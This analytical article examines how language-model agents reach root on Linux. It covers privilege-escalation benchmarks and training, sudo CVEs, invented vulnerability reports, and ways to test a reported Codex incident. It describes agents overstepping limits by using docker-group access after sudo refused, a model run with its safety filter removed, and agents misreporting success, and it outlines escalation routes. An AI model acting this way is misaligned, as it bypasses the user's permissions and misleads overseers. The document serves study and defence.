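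Some evidence favours asking. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest, and the association held after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. Asking may not be the cause, though. Agents may be more likely to ask when a task's limits are easier to see, and they would overstep less on such tasks anyway. The simulated user also answered reliably and refused every overstep an agent proposed, whereas real people are sometimes away from their desks and get tired of questions.

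That was roughly fooker's objection to the compromise, which works with one agent but not with ten. An agent could continue with whatever needs no extra rights and save its questions for later, which would help if the user reads them. Another commenter, eddythompson80, said his team had about six new projects, each with more than 700 automatically generated issues that nobody looked at. So the agent would have to ask few questions and put any request for root near the top. If nobody answers, it is better to leave that part of the job undone. This may lose a forgetful user some time, but working around the restriction could delete a cautious user's files or change a system other people rely on.

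A user who withholds a right on purpose can also say so in the project's instructions. Lim and Neo's results suggest that this works well with some models, though Kimi K3 sometimes tried to get past the lock even with the rule in its context. The tests allowed at most three exchanges after the point where each session was cut, so they don't show whether agents forget such rules in long sessions, as one commenter worried. If the user's account is in the docker group, leaving the group or switching to rootless Docker is safer than relying on a written rule.

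## How often do models reach root when they are set that task?

In experiments, researchers give a language model an ordinary user's account on a test machine and tell it to become root. Success rates range from 0% to 100%. The choice of model explains much of that range, as do the help researchers gave it, the number of attempts they allowed and what they counted as success.

### Twelve machines with one weakness each

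Most of the results come from a benchmark by Happe and colleagues, which consists of twelve virtual machines running Debian, a version of Linux. The model starts each one with an ordinary account, and there is one planted way to reach root:

- Three machines have an unsafe setuid program or an overly generous sudo rule.
- One has the user in the docker group.
- Six leave root's password or a login key where the user can find, guess or reuse it.
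- Two involve cron, the service that runs commands on a schedule. Root regularly runs a script that the user can rewrite, or backs up the user's files in an unsafe way.

All twelve routes to root rely on misconfigurations. The researchers left out kernel bugs because exploits for them often make a system unstable and existing tools already cover them. They took the categories from training courses for penetration testers, and two professionals judged the selection representative of typical training exercises.

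The researchers' program, hackingBuddyGPT, logs in to the machine remotely and sends the model a prompt with the account's name and password, the goal of becoming root, and a request for the next command. The model can only ask to run a command or test a username and password. The program carries out the request, adds the output to a history and includes that history in the next prompt, dropping the oldest part when it gets too long. A run normally ends when the program detects root access or after 60 rounds. A separate script then destroys the machine so that the next attempt starts clean.

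The researchers also tried two kinds of help. One was a hint for each machine, usually a sentence naming the type of weakness, such as a sudo misconfiguration. The other replaced the history with a short list of findings about the machine, which the model rewrote after each command.

Without hints or summaries, GPT-4-Turbo solved four of the twelve machines (33%). It solved eight with either hints or summaries alone, and ten (83%) with both. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved two machines without hints and six with them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, has 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). It solved none without hints and two with them. Summaries helped only GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better with them, and the larger version of Llama 3 did worse.

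Happe and colleagues compare these rates with a human score of 75%, but that score comes from one person, a professional tester with seven years' experience. The tester had about five minutes per machine and could use the internet and any tools. They solved nine machines without hints, one of them only after recognising a password from an earlier machine, and two more with hints. GPT-4-Turbo's best result beat the tester's unaided score by one machine, but the tester was ahead when both had hints. The published results show only one outcome per machine in each set-up, so a single lucky or unlucky run moves a score by eight percentage points.

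### How the early models failed

Happe and colleagues also read the logs and found that Llama 3 8B kept inventing actions with names similar to the two real ones. Only 30% of its 720 replies were valid as written. The researchers added a step that guessed the intended action, which raised the share to 62%, but the model still didn't reach root on any machine without a hint. About half of its replies searched for files, often repeating an earlier search with the options in a different order. Some chained so many programs together that the output was meaningless, and a professional asked about one of these commands said it looked as if the model was "faking a command".

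OpenAI's models wrote valid commands but often failed to use the output. GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly displayed a file containing root's password and searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded a script for inspecting the machine but couldn't start it because it used the wrong name for the Python interpreter.

The scheduled tasks were particularly hard because changing the script has no effect until root next runs it. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo changed the right script but checked for the result too early, then spent the remaining 35 rounds on other ideas without checking again.

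GPT-3.5-Turbo also kept trying sudo, even though every attempt returned an error that the user wasn't in the sudo rules. Codex reportedly did the opposite in May 2026, and the Codex runs that Davidovich and colleagues read suggest that newer agents are less prone to repeating failed attempts.

### What helped small models

Companies may not want to send details of their security weaknesses to an outside AI provider, so Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) looked for ways to improve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, they used the same twelve machines and an extended version of hackingBuddyGPT, with a limit of 40 rounds.

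They found six recurring failures in the logs. Small models wrote overcomplicated commands, invented actions, explored in no particular order, repeated themselves, ignored useful output and didn't know some of the techniques. The researchers chose five remedies:

- *Step-by-step reasoning.* The prompt asks the model to pick out the most important facts and think before choosing a command.
- *Retrieval.* The program searches two public references on privilege escalation and gives the model relevant passages.
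- *A checklist.* The prompt includes 47 commands for inspecting a machine, grouped by type of weakness.
- *A shorter history.* The prompt lists all earlier commands but includes only the latest output.
- *Analysis.* After each command, a separate request asks the model what the output means.

They ran each set-up three times. The table gives the share of the twelve machines that a model solved at least once.

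| Model | No help | Hint only | Remedies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not reported | not reported |

Hints and remedies each did little for the first two models, but with both, each model reached root on eight machines instead of one. GPT-4o also reached root on eight with a hint, but it had none of the remedies, so the comparison isn't equal. WhiteRabbitNeo, which its developers had trained on cybersecurity material, gained less, but it also timed out often. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused the task, so the researchers used a modified version without its safety filter. Its score shows what someone determined to misuse the model could get from it, and a user of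 the ordinary version might get less.

Counting a machine as solved after one success in three runs makes the models look more dependable than they are. Probst and colleagues also tested combinations of remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, always with hints. Analysis alone raised the number of machines it solved from two to six. The best combination added reasoning and retrieval and raised it to eight (67%), but the model solved three of those eight only once in three runs. With that combination, it reached root in less than half of all runs. The 67% may matter more to an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the chance of success in a single session.

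### Is finding the weakness the hard part?

Probst and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is finding a weakness, not exploiting it. The effect of the hints supports this conclusion. With all the remedies but no hint, Llama 3.1 8B solved two machines, and it solved six more when given a sentence about the type of weakness. Without hints, models rarely looked in places a professional would check, such as files that might contain a password. Probst and colleagues write that no model checked such files without a hint, but their results show GPT-4o solving a machine with a password in such a file unaided. It may have come across the file while looking through the user's home directory.

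However, the conclusion depends on a broad definition of discovery, in which Probst and colleagues include recognising the weakness. The small models located the weakness on seven of the twelve machines, then ignored it or failed to exploit it. On one machine, every model listed the setuid program that would have given it root, then concentrated on others that couldn't. If discovery means only having the relevant fact on the screen, the small models often discovered the weakness but didn't understand it. With hints alone, Qwen2.5 7B still got root on only one machine, so it needed more than being told where to look.

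A coding agent that looks up its account's groups will see docker on the list, but it may not know what membership allows. Codex made that connection, according to the unsigned article, while the small models tended to miss it.

Hints also caused mistakes. One mentioned a periodic backup script, and every model searched for a file literally named "backup". Another said there might be "bad sudo binaries", meaning programs that sudo shouldn't have allowed. Llama 3.1 8B found the right program but treated the hint as a warning against it and refused to use it.

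### Training a model to reach root

Training can replace some of this help. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a model even smaller than those in the previous experiments, specifically for privilege escalation.

They first trained the student model to imitate 2,000 successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They expected that showing DeepSeek the solution would make its runs shorter and more often successful, but that those runs might include steps nobody could work out from the machine itself. The student succeeded in 73.2% of runs on unseen practice machines when it learned from runs in which DeepSeek had to find the weakness unaided and the log kept its full reasoning, compared with 65.2% when it learned from runs with the solution supplied.

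In the second stage, Qwen attempted the task itself and a program rewarded its successes. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, requires a check that is automatic, easy to run and hard to fool. Root access suits it well because the program can put a new random secret in a file that only root can read before each run. Reading the secret back proves that the agent has root's rights, so no person or second model has to judge the attempt.

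The reward was +1 for reaching root and −1 for failing. A successful run could also earn a speed bonus of 0.1 × (1 − *C*/540), with a minimum of zero, where *C* is the time in seconds that the model and its commands took. The program capped the time it counted for any single slow step. A badly formed request lowered the reward by 0.05, at most once per run. Every success scored at least 0.95 and every failure at most −1, so the model couldn't raise its reward by failing quickly.

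Small changes to the reward affected how the model worked. Normann and colleagues' experiment shows that rewarding speed can make a model less careful about evidence. When they rewarded the model for using fewer rounds, it often tried familiar exploits before looking for any sign that they would work. Its success rate on unseen practice machines peaked at 90% and fell to 75% by the end of training. With the bonus for time, the rate ended at 87%. The model was allowed to attack these machines, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards make agents exceed their authority.

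### Keeping the test machines out of the training

A model that has seen a test machine might remember the answer, so Normann and colleagues trained theirs on automatically generated machines. They wrote ten generators, each planting one type of weakness and randomly choosing details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. They excluded the programs, passwords and file names used on the twelve benchmark machines, then searched every training log for them and found none. For example, the model practised with 24 unsafe setuid programs, but not with those on the benchmark. They also left out the docker group to see whether the model could handle a type of weakness it hadn't practised.

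In the final test, each model had ten runs on each of the twelve machines, 120 in all, and a run succeeded if the model reached root within 20 rounds. The original Qwen3 4B succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Imitation raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 119. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model nearly eight times the size of Qwen3 4B, succeeded in 80.8%.

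The limit on rounds had a large effect. The older DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. The models' ranking also depended on the limit. With only five rounds, the trained Qwen model beat Claude, 78.3% to 66.7%.

Normann and colleagues could control what they added to Qwen, but not what any of the models had learned before. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so the companies that built the models may have trained them on it or on discussions of it. Probst and colleagues argue from the low scores of small models that exposure alone doesn't enable a model to reach root. That is reasonable for a model that solves one machine in twelve, but it doesn't tell us how much exposure helped a model that solves them all.

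Claude's perfect score also means that this benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Broader tests of hacking ability aren't a substitute. CyBench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities, but neither overall score measures how often a model gets from an ordinary Linux account to root.

### The docker machine

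One of the twelve machines closely resembles the situation in the Codex report. The user belongs to the docker group, and the agent has to use that membership to get root access to the host. In the experiments by Happe and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo solved it in every set-up, sometimes in only two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B later solved it in ten runs out of ten. Models available in May could therefore readily use this technique, whatever happened on the PC in that report.

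The trained Qwen model solved the Docker machine in two of ten runs. It succeeded in every run on the other eleven machines, which gave it an overall score of 93.3%. In each failed run it noticed the docker group and usually became root inside a container, but it didn't get from there to the host. Gemma hadn't had this training, so Normann and colleagues suspect that success on this machine depends mainly on what a model learned about Docker in its original training.

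A root prompt inside a container looks much like one on the host, but the container's root can't necessarily read the host's files. Normann and colleagues could tell the two apart because they required a secret from the target machine. Probst and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent got a root shell or found root's password. If their program accepted a root shell inside a container, some of their docker successes may not have reached root on the host.

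### A success that the program missed

In *PenTest2.0*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a single vulnerable machine and ten turns to reach root. A sudo rule on the machine let the user run a text-processing program as root, and that program could start others. The model reached root with all seven combinations of prompting techniques they tested.

The program's own records would give a success rate of four out of seven, because it failed to recognise three of these successes. In those three, the model opened an interactive root shell, which waited for input and returned nothing that the program could read. The program recorded a connection error and continued to the tenth turn. A person had to check the machine to learn that the model had succeeded.

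The model was only partly at fault for repeating an ineffective command, although Al-Sinani and Mitchell blame it. It had not followed an instruction to supply a version that would run without input. But a prompt from one of their runs shows that the program also sent the model a message saying it hadn't gained root, after a command that would have opened a root shell. The model then had no good basis for identifying the reporting as the problem. When a person suggested a command that prints the current user's identity, the program could confirm success on that turn. The model already had a way to reach root, so what the hint fixed was the check.

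The experiment also shows that comparing set-ups using a few runs is risky. Step-by-step reasoning alone took two turns in the run that Al-Sinani and Mitchell tabulated and one turn in some others. They suggest that reasoning combined with human hints may be the best choice, because it needed only one turn. But they ran that combination only once, and their program didn't accept hints until the second turn, so the run used reasoning alone.

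The perfect score was also partly due to the preparation. Before the model's first turn, the program inspected the machine and gave the model a summary that included the user's sudo rights, which did much of the searching that Probst and colleagues found difficult for small models. A person also had to approve every command. This was sensible, since during the project the model had proposed compressing the entire file system, which could have crashed a small machine, and had sometimes assumed sudo rights that the user didn't have.

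### What planted weaknesses and hints do to the rates

Every machine in these experiments had a route to root, so the rates estimate how often a model succeeds when a known type of weakness is present. To estimate how often it would succeed on developers' computers in general, we would also need to know what proportion of them have such a weakness, which none of these studies measured. If one in five did, a model that always succeeded in the tests would reach root on about 20% of developers' computers, provided that the real weaknesses were no harder to find.

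Success rates also depend on the mix of weaknesses. The benchmark average gives the docker group the same weight as a root password of "root", although the docker group is probably much more common on developers' computers. The trained Qwen model's results suggest that its success rate would be nearer 20% than 93.3% on laptops where the docker group was the only weakness, while Claude's would still be close to 100%.

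It is harder to say how planting a single weakness affects the difficulty. A real computer has years of accumulated files and settings that could hide a weakness, but it may also have several weaknesses, and an agent needs only one. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any secure machines. Their results therefore can't show whether a model would recognise that there was no way to reach root and stop.

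The models were also told to become root, so the results don't measure how often a coding agent would try this unasked. In hackingBuddyGPT, the prompt also includes the user's password, which a coding agent running in the background on Maria's laptop usually wouldn't know. On one machine root has the same password, so a model can succeed just by trying it.

Hints make the rates even harder to apply to an agent working alone. Probst and colleagues defend them as the sort of information that a common inspection tool would provide. Happe and colleagues had tested this directly by running such a tool on each machine and having GPT-4-Turbo turn the output into three suggestions. These raised the model's score from four machines to five, while the researchers' own hints raised it to eight. The researchers had planted each weakness, so their hints always referred to the right one. For one of the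 scheduled tasks, they even identified the script and stated that root ran it regularly.

Success rates measured without hints better show what an agent could do by itself. Normann and colleagues gave every model the same general instructions on every machine, so Claude's perfect score didn't depend on being told where to look. General instructions can still help a weaker model a lot. When the researchers cut the instructions to the task, the starting access and the condition for finishing, the untrained Qwen model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the trained version's stayed at around 90%.

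## Why can a suggestion look right and still be wrong?

The researchers planted a way to reach root on each of the twelve benchmark machines, but Maria's laptop may not have one. An assistant may describe a real flaw that her laptop doesn't have, or a flaw that doesn't exist anywhere, and either suggestion can look just as plausible as a correct one.

### Two sudo flaws from June 2025

On 30 June 2025, Todd C. Miller announced two flaws in sudo that Rich Mirch, a researcher at the security company Stratascale, had reported. Each can let an ordinary user run commands as root, but under quite different conditions.

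CVE-2025-32462 mainly affects organisations that use the same rules file on many machines. Sudo's host option lets users list what the rules allow them to do on another machine. Miller intended it only for listing (*CVE-2025-32462*, 2025), but a bug let users add it to a real command. Sudo then applied the other machine's rules and ran the command on the current one. If the rules gave Maria full rights on a test server and none on the production server, she could use the test server's rule to become root in production.

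She would need such a rule, though. A user gains nothing if the rules don't mention her or if her rule already covers all machines. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32462*, a system is vulnerable only if its configuration differs from the default. A personal laptop with its own rules file would rarely be vulnerable.

CVE-2025-32463 is a flaw in sudo's chroot option, which runs a command with a directory of the user's choice in place of the top of the file system, if the rules allow it. From version 1.9.14, sudo used that directory while it was still checking the rules. A user could therefore get sudo to load their own code as root, even if the rules didn't list them, according to Miller's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025). The attack only works on systems that support a configuration file called nsswitch.conf, as most Linux distributions do. Attackers are reportedly using this flaw, according to the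 Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*.

The host flaw affects sudo versions 1.8.8 to 1.9.17, and the chroot flaw affects versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17. Miller fixed both in 1.9.17p1. He also marked the chroot option for removal because it is error-prone and few people seem to use it.

Severity scores don't help much in deciding which flaw matters more. On a ten-point scale, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the host flaw 8.8 and the chroot flaw 7.8, whereas the CVE programme's website gives them 2.8 and 9.3. Red Hat gives them 7 and 7.8, according to its page on the host flaw and its *CVE-2025-32463*. The scorers disagree about how difficult an attack is and how much harm it can do. For the host flaw, both depend on the rules an organisation has written.

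Official notices can also disagree about the conditions. Ubuntu's *USN-7604-1* (2025) limits the chroot flaw to systems whose rules allow the chroot option. Miller and Red Hat say the account needs no entry in the rules, and the mechanism supports them, since sudo could load the user's code before it had finished deciding whether to allow the request. Ubuntu's description is therefore probably wrong, and an assistant that relied on it might tell Maria that an unpatched laptop was safe. Tenable, which makes the Nessus vulnerability scanner, repeats the condition in *Ubuntu 22.04 LTS / 24.04 LTS / 24.10 / 25.04*, but it copied the text from Ubuntu, so it isn't independent confirmation.

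### Why the version number can mislead

An assistant that knows these version ranges may conclude that a machine is vulnerable because its sudo is older than 1.9.17p1. This is often wrong, because Linux distributions backport security fixes, which means they apply the fix to the older version they already ship. Debian does this in its stable releases because users rely on the exact behaviour of a release, and a new version could break something.

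Debian 12, for example, comes with sudo 1.9.13p3, which is in the affected range for the host flaw. But Debian's *CVE-2025-32462* lists the package 1.9.13p3-1+deb12u2 as fixed, and only the suffix shows that it was patched. Ubuntu 24.04 comes with sudo 1.9.15p5, which is in the affected range for both flaws. Ubuntu (2025) patched both without changing that version number, and released the package less than two hours after Miller's announcement.

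An old version of sudo can also be safe because it predates the mistake. Debian 12 never had the chroot flaw because the faulty code came later, according to Debian's *CVE-2025-32463*. The flaw doesn't affect Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 either, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) lists Ubuntu 22.04 as unaffected.

Red Hat warns in *Backporting Security Fixes* that some security scanners make the same mistake as the assistant and raise false alarms about packages that already have the fix. Tenable says its Nessus scanner didn't test for the two sudo flaws and relied on the version number the software reported. Tenable wrote this check for Ubuntu, so the check can presumably compare the full package version and allow for backports. But a version number can't show whether sudo's rules name another host.

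### The same suggestion on three machines

Suppose an assistant tells Maria that sudo on her machine is older than 1.9.17p1, so it has two known flaws and either will give her root. Here is how that would turn out on three invented machines:

| Machine | Sudo version | Host flaw | Chroot flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 24.04 laptop with all updates | 1.9.15p5 | Fails: Ubuntu has patched it | Fails: Ubuntu has patched it |
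| Debian 12 server, last updated in spring 2025, with company-wide rules that give Maria full rights on a different server | 1.9.13p3 | Works | Fails: this version never had it |
| Ubuntu 24.04 laptop, last updated in spring 2025, with no rule for Maria | 1.9.15p5 | Fails: she has no rule to borrow | Works |

The assistant is right about the version on all three machines, but wrong that each flaw will work on all of them. The two laptops have the same version number, although one is safe and the other isn't. To tell them apart, the assistant would need the full package version, which it can easily look up if it can run commands. For the server, it would also need to know the sudo rules, which may be in a central directory on another machine.

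A chat assistant has only the information Maria types. If she pastes in the short version number and asks whether her sudo is vulnerable, the most useful thing it can do is ask for her distribution and the full package version.

### A sandbox can change the answer

Where a command runs can matter as much as what is on the machine. Suppose the assistant is a coding agent on the unpatched laptop, and its harness runs commands in a sandbox with the "no new privileges" flag set. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set this flag, every program it starts inherits the flag, and no process can clear it. In the sandbox, sudo therefore starts without root's rights, so exploiting either flaw there can't provide them.

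This arrangement is common. OpenAI says that Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, using a program called bubblewrap on Linux. Codex also sets the flag on commands it runs in this sandbox.

A failed attempt can also mislead. The agent might report that the exploit doesn't work and conclude that Ubuntu has patched the laptop, but the attempt shows only that the sandbox blocks the exploit. Maria's own terminal normally doesn't have the flag, so the same exploit would work if she ran it there.

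The flag prevents a process from gaining rights by starting a program, but it doesn't restrict services that already run as root. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an account whose programs all have the flag would first need to compromise something without it to gain more rights. The docker route requires no compromise, so it stays open if the sandbox lets an agent reach the Docker socket.

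### Vulnerabilities that don't exist

An assistant can also cite a CVE for a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* (Raina and Singh, 2026) describes BuaJi, a code review bot that invented a CVE and recommended dangerous fixes. An engineer had built it to comment on his team's code changes. It could read and comment, but it couldn't edit the code or alter the company's cloud systems. Those limits couldn't stop a colleague from believing a comment and acting on it.

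Singh, one of the writers, is also the source of the story, which he submitted to a social media contest that Docker ran for stories of agents misbehaving. He is probably the engineer in it, because the link to BuaJi's code leads to an account called kitarp29, which starts with his first name, Pratik, spelled backwards. That would make the story first-hand, but it is still one person's contest entry, and Docker published it in a series that promotes its own sandboxes. BuaJi also ran on the engineer's own hardware, so its model may have been smaller and more likely to make things up than the leading models.

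Better evidence comes from a batch of false reports in summer 2026, many about SQLite, a widely used database library. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, a new GitHub account posted 55 vulnerability reports within days. JFrog, a software security company, found that 54 were fabrications. The remaining report described a real bug but added false details.

The fake vulnerability reports in JFrog's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* were specific enough to be convincing. One names functions that don't exist, another cites lines that aren't in the source code, and a third shows a real function with the wrong number of arguments. A fourth attributes a flaw in one version of SQLite to a function that the developers added a year after that version. A reader would have to check the source code of the right version to notice any of these errors.

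GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, classified the write-ups as machine-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than JFrog's check of the code, but the reports are false whether or not a machine wrote them.

Looking up the CVE number, which is the usual advice, would have made things worse in this case because some of the fakes had reached the NVD, which marked them critical. Red Hat briefly gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0 before lowering it to 7.6. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, rejected the whole batch after JFrog published its findings. Hyrax quotes Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, who wrote that MITRE and most other bodies that assign the numbers "operate on the honor system". They trust whoever requests a number to have checked the facts.

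If a number isn't in the catalogue, Maria has good reason to doubt the assistant, although it may have mistyped the number of a real flaw. If the number is there, that shows only that somebody has reported such a flaw. An assistant that picked up one of the SQLite entries before MITRE rejected it could keep repeating it afterward. Debian notes that even a CVE for a real bug isn't necessarily a serious threat to a Debian system.

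### Demonstrations that were bound to work

Maria might ask the assistant to prove its claim. Suppose it creates a virtual machine with an old release of sudo, adds some rules, runs the exploit and shows her a root prompt. Whether this proves anything depends largely on the rules it added.

Miller's announcement of the host flaw demonstrates it with an example user, Alice, who has full rights on a machine called cerebus and none on another called hades. He first shows that sudo lists no rights for her on hades, then shows her running a command there as root. Because she had no rights on hades to begin with, a reader can tell that the bug let her run the command.

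He contrasts Alice with Bob, whose rule gives him full rights on all machines, so Bob can become root on hades whether or not sudo has the bug. If the assistant gave its test user a rule like Bob's, it could use the host option on an old release, reach root and report a successful exploit. The output would look much the same as Alice's, but the root access would have come from the rule rather than the bug.

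The choice of rules also matters for the disagreement over the chroot flaw. If the test machine's rules allow the chroot option, an attack should succeed whether Miller or Ubuntu is right about the conditions. Only a test from an account without permission to use that option can show which of them is right.

A suggestion can be misleading without anyone intending it. If an exploit fails on the test machine, a coding agent may change the machine, perhaps by installing a different release or adding a rule, and keep trying until the exploit succeeds. Maria's laptop would need to meet the same conditions for the exploit to work there. She may never learn about the changes if the agent's final message shows only the successful run.

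To guard against this when testing the SQLite reports, JFrog built the official releases from source in isolated containers, so that nothing left over from other work could affect the result, and ran each report's proof of concept exactly as written. A failure under those conditions is evidence against the report. If a tester had repaired the proof of concept until it did something, they might have ended up testing a different claim.

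### Root in the wrong place

Even a real root prompt may not be what Maria needs. The software company GitLab offers workspaces that run in containers on a company's servers. A GitLab tutorial (2024) describes a developer who wants to install a small tool in her workspace. Sudo fails because GitLab had set the "no new privileges" flag to prevent anyone from using a workspace to gain rights on the underlying server.

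Administrators can now allow sudo in these workspaces if they also strengthen the isolation, for instance with user namespaces. The developer can then become root and install her tool, but only in that workspace. An agent that checked its identity there would see that it was root, which would be true inside the workspace but wouldn't mean that it controlled the server.

The same confusion could happen on Maria's laptop. Suppose she asks an agent to correct a protected settings file, and it starts a container in which it is root. It edits a file with the right name, reads the file back and finds the new setting. But if it never gave the container access to the laptop's own files, it has edited the container's copy. Reading the same copy back doesn't reveal the mistake, so the agent wrongly reports success, and Maria's program keeps using the old setting.

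The trained Qwen model also got stuck as root inside a container on the benchmark's docker machine. A harness can also misreport the result to the model, as Al-Sinani and Mitchell's program did. When an agent reports an outcome, it is worth checking the file on the laptop itself, preferably from outside the session that changed it.

### What can go wrong if Maria just tries it

Running the suggestion may seem the quickest way to find out whether it works, but this can do harm whether it succeeds or fails.

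If a suggested attack works, somebody's code runs as root. With the chroot flaw, the attack makes sudo load code that the attacker supplies. If Maria downloads a proof of concept that she can't read, whoever wrote it decides what that code does, and it could install a back door as well as open a root prompt. Code that the assistant wrote itself may not be malicious, but any mistake in it would also run as root.

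A suggestion that fails may still have changed files or services. Sudo may also have logged a refused request and emailed the administrator. On a company machine, Maria would then have to explain why her account appeared to be attacking it.

The next step after a failed attempt can be riskier than the attempt itself. Sudo's error message about the "no new privileges" flag suggests disabling it, and an agent in the middle of a task may treat this as its next step. In GitLab's case, disabling the flag without adding the stronger isolation would have removed a protection for the server running the workspaces.

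A suggested repair can go wrong too. For the host flaw, Red Hat advises removing rules for other machines. This is reasonable if only one machine uses that copy of the rules, but in a master file that a company distributes to all its servers, the same edit could delete rules the other servers need. Red Hat lists no such workaround for the chroot flaw, so if an assistant offers one, Maria should ask where it came from.

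Maria can avoid most of this by checking for the flaw without exploiting it. Debian recommends reading the package's changelog or comparing its exact version with the one in the security advisory, and neither requires root. If the laptop is vulnerable, its administrator should install the update. Ubuntu says a standard system update is normally enough. Maria still won't have her database, but she can ask the administrator for it at the same time.

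### What an expert would still need to know

Someone who knows sudo well would catch some bad suggestions just by reading them. They would notice the false claim that the host flaw works for users without any rule, and might recognise 1.9.15p5 as the version that Ubuntu 24.04 patched.

Red Hat and the NVD handle vulnerability reports all the time, but both accepted invented SQLite reports for a while. JFrog found the fabrications by comparing the reports with the source code and running the proofs of concept. Its researchers may also have been more suspicious, but anyone with the source code could have looked for the missing functions.

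A suggestion about Maria's machine is harder for an outsider to judge because it depends on facts that aren't public. If she forwarded the assistant's message to Miller, even he would have to ask which distribution she uses, what the full package version is and whether the sudo rules name any other machines. He would also need to know whether the command would run in her own terminal or in the agent's sandbox.

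## How can such a claim be tested?

The easiest way to get the missing facts is to build a machine on which they are all known and test the claim there. One example is the claim in the Codex report that an agent used the docker group to change a protected file after its sudo request failed. This claim needs two different tests, one for whether the route works on a given machine and another for whether an agent would take it if nobody suggested it.

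### A procedure in seven steps

Each step below helps test only some of the six claims in the Codex report, which range from whether the exchange took place to how often agents do this.

1. State the claim before running anything. Write down the rights the agent starts with, what will count as success and how many runs there will be. This settles none of the six claims, but it fixes which one the test is about and stops the tester from redefining success after seeing the output.
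2. Record the model version, the harness, the whole prompt, the permission settings and an image of the system (a copy of its entire disk). If these records come from the original session, they show what the user had allowed. If the tester has reconstructed them, they show only what the user would have allowed under those settings.
3. Use a disposable virtual machine with no connection to other systems and no real passwords on it. This protects other people and settles no claim by itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation built around ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, so the tester should check the isolation before the first run.
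4. Let an oracle outside the model determine the result. An oracle is the check that establishes whether an attempt succeeded. On an image of the original PC, this settles whether the route worked there.
5. Run a negative control, which is the same attempt on a copy where it should fail. For the docker route, the copy could have a user who isn't in the docker group. If the route works on several ordinary installations and fails on the controls, it works on other machines of that kind.
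6. Repeat the test from a clean snapshot. This gives a rate for one model with one prompt on one machine, which is as close as a laboratory test can get to showing how often agents do this.
7. Publish the full log. A log of the original session is the best evidence that the exchange took place, although someone could forge it. It may also show whether the agent looked the technique up.

No step properly settles whether the model devised the route, since even a full log can't show what it learned in training.

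### Replaying the commands or rerunning the model

A tester can replay or rerun a reported incident. Replaying means running the commands from the log on a fresh copy of the machine, with no model involved. Rerunning means giving the model the same task on a fresh copy and letting it choose its own commands.

Rerunning the recorded commands tests whether the route around sudo works. If they change the protected file again, it works on that system image, whoever or whatever wrote them. Giving the agent the same task again tests its behavior, but it may choose differently on each attempt, so one run in which it stops and asks doesn't refute the report. If the recorded commands failed on an exact copy of the system, that would be stronger evidence against the report, although some routes depend on timing or on a service that happened to be running.

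Old material often needs repairs before it runs, and a careless repair can change what the test shows. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, set a sensible limit on repairs when auditing software from research papers on validating vulnerabilities with language models. Chen first ran each package as published and, if that failed, allowed repairs to the environment, such as installing a missing library, but not to the exploit or the oracle. Ten of the 18 packages completed their own workflow unchanged, and one more did so after repairs. Most of the others lacked a usable list of the software they needed or relied on outside services and data.

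### Checking for access

The oracle for the docker claim can be a file comparison. The tester saves a copy of the protected file before each run, and afterwards a program outside the virtual machine compares the file on the disk with that copy. The agent's report of success does not count as evidence, and neither does a root prompt, which may belong to a container.

A random secret can likewise be used to test a claim about reading protected data, as Normann and colleagues did. *Antiproof* (2026), a system for finding and proving vulnerabilities, applies this idea more widely. According to the paper, the system's oracle sets a challenge in the test environment and then examines the environment's state independently of the model trying to solve the challenge.

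It also matters where the tester puts the secret. For its Linux kernel tasks, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) puts the secret on a storage device that a process can't read merely by becoming root inside a user namespace. The agent has to get out of the sandbox to read it.

Even a genuine secret doesn't show how the agent got it. If the tester accidentally left root's password in a readable file, the agent might use that instead of Docker. It would have reached root, but the run would be no evidence for the Docker claim, and the tester could only find this out from the log.

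### CyberGym: before and after a patch

A software bug needs a different test, because triggering one doesn't necessarily give access to anything. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares how a program behaves before and after its developers fixed the bug. The benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and nearly all are memory-handling errors. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to find bugs.

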